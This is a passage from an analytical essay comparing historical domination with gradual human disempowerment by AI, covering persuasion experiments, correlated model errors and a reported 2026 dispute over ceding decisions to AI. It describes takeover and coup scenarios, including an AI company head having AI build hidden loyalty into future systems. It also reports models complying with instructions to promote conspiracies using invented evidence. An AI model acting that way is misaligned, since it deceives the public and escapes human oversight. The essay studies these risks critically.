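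Kulveit and colleagues do not expect these institutions to keep one another in check. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence voters and lawmakers. If the government taxes those companies and gives everyone an income, people will rely on the government for money even though it no longer depends on them.

The argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and some of its history is one-sided. Kulveit and colleagues cite public schooling as something states provided because they needed their citizens. But Paglayan found that rulers often built schools after revolts because they wanted obedience. A ruler who depends on people therefore has reason to manage their beliefs as well as to serve them. A ruler who no longer needed their cooperation might not bother to persuade them of anything. In that case, belief management by AI would matter most during the transition,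 while people could still stop it.

### Why the point of no return might come early

People can resist a transfer of power to AI as long as employers need workers, armies need soldiers and politicians need votes, but they will resist only if they think something is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a period in which the economy grows quickly and public services improve, which could hide people's loss of influence. By the time the harm became obvious, a strike might cost employers nothing because the machines would keep working.

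If this is right, the point of no return would come before any visible catastrophe, while a satisfied public still had power but did not use it. Waiting for clear evidence of harm would then be a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

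This reasoning can easily become impossible to disprove. Bahrami (2025), who adapts the idea of hegemony to AI under the name "AIgemony", writes that people governed through AI are often unaware of their oppression. If their contentment counts as proof of domination, so would their discontent, and Polsby's objection applies. A better test is to give people the missing facts and real alternatives and see whether they change their minds, as Chen and Yang did when they gave Beijing students access to foreign news.

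The persuasion experiments covered subjects such as basic income, social media and British policy. They did not test whether people would give up a vote or the right to switch off an AI system. Even where the experiments measured changes of opinion well, it is therefore conjecture that similar persuasion could lead people to accept being ruled.

### The dispute of November 2026

People might also hand over power deliberately. Mills reported for Axios on 25 November 2026 that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, eventually let superintelligent AI make decisions for it (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills presented this as a debate about whether to step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency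 and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that people must not give up self-determination or legitimate government for efficiency or security. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

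The executives named in these reports all rejected rule by AI, and all run businesses that could suffer if the public thought they favored it. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei defended giving AI more independence in particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thought it was often desirable and would save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, including its use to develop more powerful systems by itself.

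Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but it does not remove the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government could let AI draft a law, then interpret it, then decide who has broken it. Handing over each task might be an improvement, and no one would ever have to vote for rule by AI.

Castro also mentions recent polls showing substantial public concern about AI and the data centres that run it. General concern is weak evidence about what people would accept in practice. Someone can worry about AI and still prefer to have it decide their benefit claim, especially if an overworked official would take six months.

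## Where the comparison with AI fails

La Boétie's advice to stop obeying the tyrant assumed that the tyrant needed his subjects, as nearly every ruler in the historical cases did. Planters needed slaves to pick cotton, French governors needed Africans to build roads, and East Germany's leaders needed men who would shoot. A ruler with capable enough AI might need none of them. Other differences between AI and past rulers are more reassuring, and a few could make domination either more or less likely.

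### Rulers who need nothing from the ruled

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much an economy still depends on ordinary people. They argue that although past governments could be very cruel, a system that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, a general strike would do a ruler almost no harm. In the worst case, they write, people would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

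A few historical rulers came close to this position. Colonists in much of North America and Australia wanted land more than labour, so Indigenous people there could win little by refusing to work. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a milder case, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that people would still own land, companies and shares. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Companies would also still have to make what human customers want to buy.

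Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so if his argument is right, rule by a few rich and powerful people is more likely than rule by AI. For everyone else the difference might be small. Property also protects its owner only while a government enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state income can lose everything at once. Nobody can test either argument yet, because most governments still depend on taxes on people's work and spending.

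### Soldiers and officials who cannot defect

Colonial governments lasted as long as local collaborators thought cooperating was worthwhile, and the East German government fell when its forces held back. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could free a ruler from depending on other people's cooperation. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. In another, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with AI and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, with no employees left to report it.

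Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a ruler might not need to automate the whole army to seize power. He could then use machines to replace even the allies who had helped him, and would no longer need the pyramid of helpers that La Boétie described.

Forethought wrote in its April 2025 report that all this required AI much more advanced than anything then available. It would also take robots that can do a soldier's job. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1.

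But AI intermediaries don't have to be obedient. Developers could train them to put the law above any leader, and governments could buy them from several suppliers. An AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to bribe or frighten than a military officer.

One experiment gives a small indication of how AI systems respond to a bad order. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to talk people into conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in 63 per cent. This is a little like Anderson Edwards telling slaves the opposite of what his master had ordered. But the other three models, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. Edwards's master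 also could not rewrite Edwards's beliefs, whereas a company that has trained one model to refuse can train the next to comply.

### Answers that nobody else hears

When Charles Colcock Jones preached that enslaved people who ran away must return to their masters, half the congregation walked out, and everyone there could see who else objected. People who reject a chatbot's answer do so alone and don't see others rejecting it.

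Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to make them only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and never by more than one point. Personalisation may have a greater effect on how people relate to the AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which personalisation did not improve people's social or emotional health but made them more inclined to see AI as a friend than as a tool.

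That could matter because dissent has usually formed among friends. Slaves prayed in whispers in the quarters, and Chanda called her landlord a thief at her own table. Someone who takes the same complaint to a chatbot may get sympathy and good advice but never learn that her neighbours are just as angry. The company that runs the chatbot may also keep a record that a government could demand.

Kuran's ten people can illustrate the danger. In the version of his example that tips, their thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80, with the last at 100, and open opposition spreads from one person to nine. Suppose everyone now gets their news from AI assistants that leave out half of the real opposition. The first person protests anyway, so real opposition is 10 per cent, but the second person sees only 5. She needs to see 10, so she stays at home, and so do the other eight. Opposition remains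 at 10 per cent instead of reaching 90, although the police have arrested nobody and everyone dislikes the government as much as before.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The example is also unusually delicate, because each person who joins sees exactly as much opposition as they need, so hiding even a twentieth of it would stop the chain. If every threshold were half as high, opposition would still reach 90 per cent. An assistant that accurately told people how many others shared their complaint could instead set off a protest that would not otherwise have started.

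So far, people seem to discuss politics mostly outside conversations with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These figures cover only one chatbot and may leave out complaints about a boss or a landlord, with which much political anger begins.

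Velez and colleagues also point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. This makes a chatbot easier to check than a landlord's ledger or a master's private threat, though checking is harder if its answers depend on what it has stored about each user.

### Asking a different chatbot

A Qing farmer who doubted the village scholar's explanation of an eclipse could ask another scholar, but both men had memorised the same books. Someone who doubts a chatbot can ask a rival company's product, which helps only if the two products make different mistakes.

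*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. Their average correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Among human forecasters the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

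√((1 + 2*r*) / 3)

Consulting all three chatbots removes only 8 per cent of the error when the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.77, compared with 32 per cent for three people with *r* at 0.2.

These were older models, but other research supports the same conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that models also give very similar answers to open-ended questions, probably in part because companies train them on much of the same web text. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that most pairs of models leaned the same way on matters of opinion, though less strongly if they came from different companies.

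Competition should therefore protect people better against a slant that one company adds than against one that every company picks up from the same source. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, users of other chatbots could see that something was wrong with Grok. If a government fills the web with its own news, all the chatbots may repeat it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

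People can also test an AI's answers for themselves, which no one could do with the claim that God had chosen the king. They can run a program it writes or look up a quotation it gives. But the beliefs that keep people quiet are often about what would happen if they resisted, or whether a country could manage without its present rulers. Those are much harder to check, because people would have to resist or remove their rulers to find out.

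### Correcting false beliefs, and creating them

AI has talked many people out of false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had AI argue against it. In the first of two experiments, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who discussed something unrelated.

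Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the conversation to find out what made it work. The effect did not clearly change when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The method also worked on people who distrusted AI, though rather less well. These results suggest that people were responding to evidence and not just deferring to a machine.

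But evidence can mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, using a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. Participants rated the case for the theory as stronger, although a fact-check classified about a quarter of its claims as false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues note that people cannot check facts in the middle of a conversation.

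A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Instructing the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the remaining rise came from true facts that the AI had selected to give a false impression. Government propagandists also know how to do this, and checking each claim separately will not expose it.

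In these experiments the researchers decided which beliefs were false and made sure that the correction followed. A ruler could use the same method on true suspicions. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who suspected a plot within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman. Talking to AI about it lowered their belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI had fewer facts to offer, so it relied more on urging caution and asking people to reflect. This advice was sensible in 2024, but a miner who suspected union officials of arranging Joseph Yablonski's murder in 1969 would have been right.

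It is uncertain how long such corrections last. Two months later, participants who had discussed the Trump shooting with AI were less likely than others to think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. A similar experiment on the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk had no clear effect on what people believed about a later attack on a church.

### Power without a doctrine

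Chinese emperors, slaveholders and communist parties each had a doctrine they wanted people to accept. Most companies that sell AI want customers, and do not need them to believe that AI should rule. If nobody is trying to justify domination, people may be less likely to accept it.

People could still lose control without a plot, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, but Davidson doubts that everyone could. A few dozen people lead the top AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If their AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably serves the people it works for, it will warn them that they are losing power, and they are few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also expects a gradual loss of control to leave time to study the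 problem and respond.

This last point is less convincing if people are content while it happens. Davidson himself imagines how they might become content. Those who profit from handing over control could adopt views that make it seem right, and customers could choose assistants that play down the risk. Many slaveholders persuaded themselves that they were benevolent in much the same way, without any ruler having to teach them.

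Without a doctrine, critics would also have less to appeal to. Indian nationalists could demand that the British keep Queen Victoria's promises, but people who lose influence because many offices each bought better software may have no promise to cite and no ruler to hold responsible. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and users can hold the companies to them, but a company can rewrite its document whenever it likes.

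### Kings and aristocrats

In most historical cases, the people who accepted domination were already subject to it. Humans still control AI, so the kings and nobles who gave up power may be a closer parallel. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made this comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but the Industrial Revolution created enormous wealth that mostly went to others. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

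Matthew Barnett was more optimistic in his January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy, and that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy as a whole was growing. He concluded that a peaceful decline in human power might be just as acceptable.

The history is less peaceful than either version suggests. Parliament's army defeated Charles I before his judges condemned him, James II fled from an invading army in 1688, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later kings who gave up power peacefully knew what had happened to these three. On this reading, the precedent supports fears of a violent takeover by AI more than fears of a gradual one.

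Persuasion did play a part. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles in the French National Assembly renounced their feudal privileges one after another. Many had read the philosophers who attacked those privileges, and some seem to have been sincere. But peasants had been burning country houses for weeks, and nobody can say how many nobles would have given up their privileges without that threat.

French nobles read Voltaire partly because few writers who defended the nobility were as funny. AI may remove this scarcity of talented writing. If anyone can produce brilliant arguments cheaply, people who want humans to stay in charge could match much better-funded opponents, and the better case might win. But both sides would need to reach the same readers, and whether they can depends on who runs the assistants that choose what people see.

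Barnett's comparison is weakest on what happens to people after they lose power. A duke who lost his privileges became a citizen, with a vote and the same legal protections as everyone else. The people who replaced him were also human and wanted many of the same protections for themselves. Nothing guarantees that humans would keep a citizen's standing under AI, and if they lost power, they could not easily take it back.

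### Delegation or domination

People often hand decisions to others, and sometimes it would be foolish not to. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from aligned AI, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could represent people in lawmaking that affects them when they lack the capacity to follow it, which might bring laws closer to what they want. Someone who accepts such an arrangement because it works is not necessarily deceived.

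But an arrangement can benefit people and still be domination, as Dov's landlord's loan of seed shows. Davidson compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and colonial governors also compared their subjects to children. He may be right about AI, though they were wrong about Africans and Indians. The colonial comparison was dangerous because only the rulers could decide whether it was true, and their subjects could not remove them if it was false.

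Whether people have delegated a decision or submitted to a power depends on whether they can check it, reverse it and leave. Suppose two cities let AI decide claims for housing benefit, and a claim now takes a day instead of six months. In the first city, claimants receive the reasons and can appeal to an official who can overrule the system. The city keeps enough trained staff to take the work back, and anyone who prefers a human decision can have one without losing their home while they wait. The second city has dismissed the staff, its official approves whatever the system recommends, and people who object to the system get no benefit. Only the second city's residents are dominated, even though both cities pay the same claims equally fast and their residents may be equally satisfied.

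Claimants do not have to understand the system themselves. Few patients can judge a surgeon's work, but other surgeons can, and a patient can go to a different hospital. AI could weaken these checks. In *Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues warn that AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing such decisions may also require AI, and if the reviewing system shares the first one's mistakes, the review will miss them.

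Individuals may also be able to leave a system when their society as a whole cannot. Anyone can delete a chatbot, but nobody can opt out of a tax office or a court. For those institutions, being able to leave means that voters, including those who were children when an earlier majority accepted the system, can replace it.

The ability to reverse a decision is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing, because officials retire and skills fade while the system keeps working. A city that believes it could manage without AI can test this by switching the system off for a week every year and letting its staff decide the claims.
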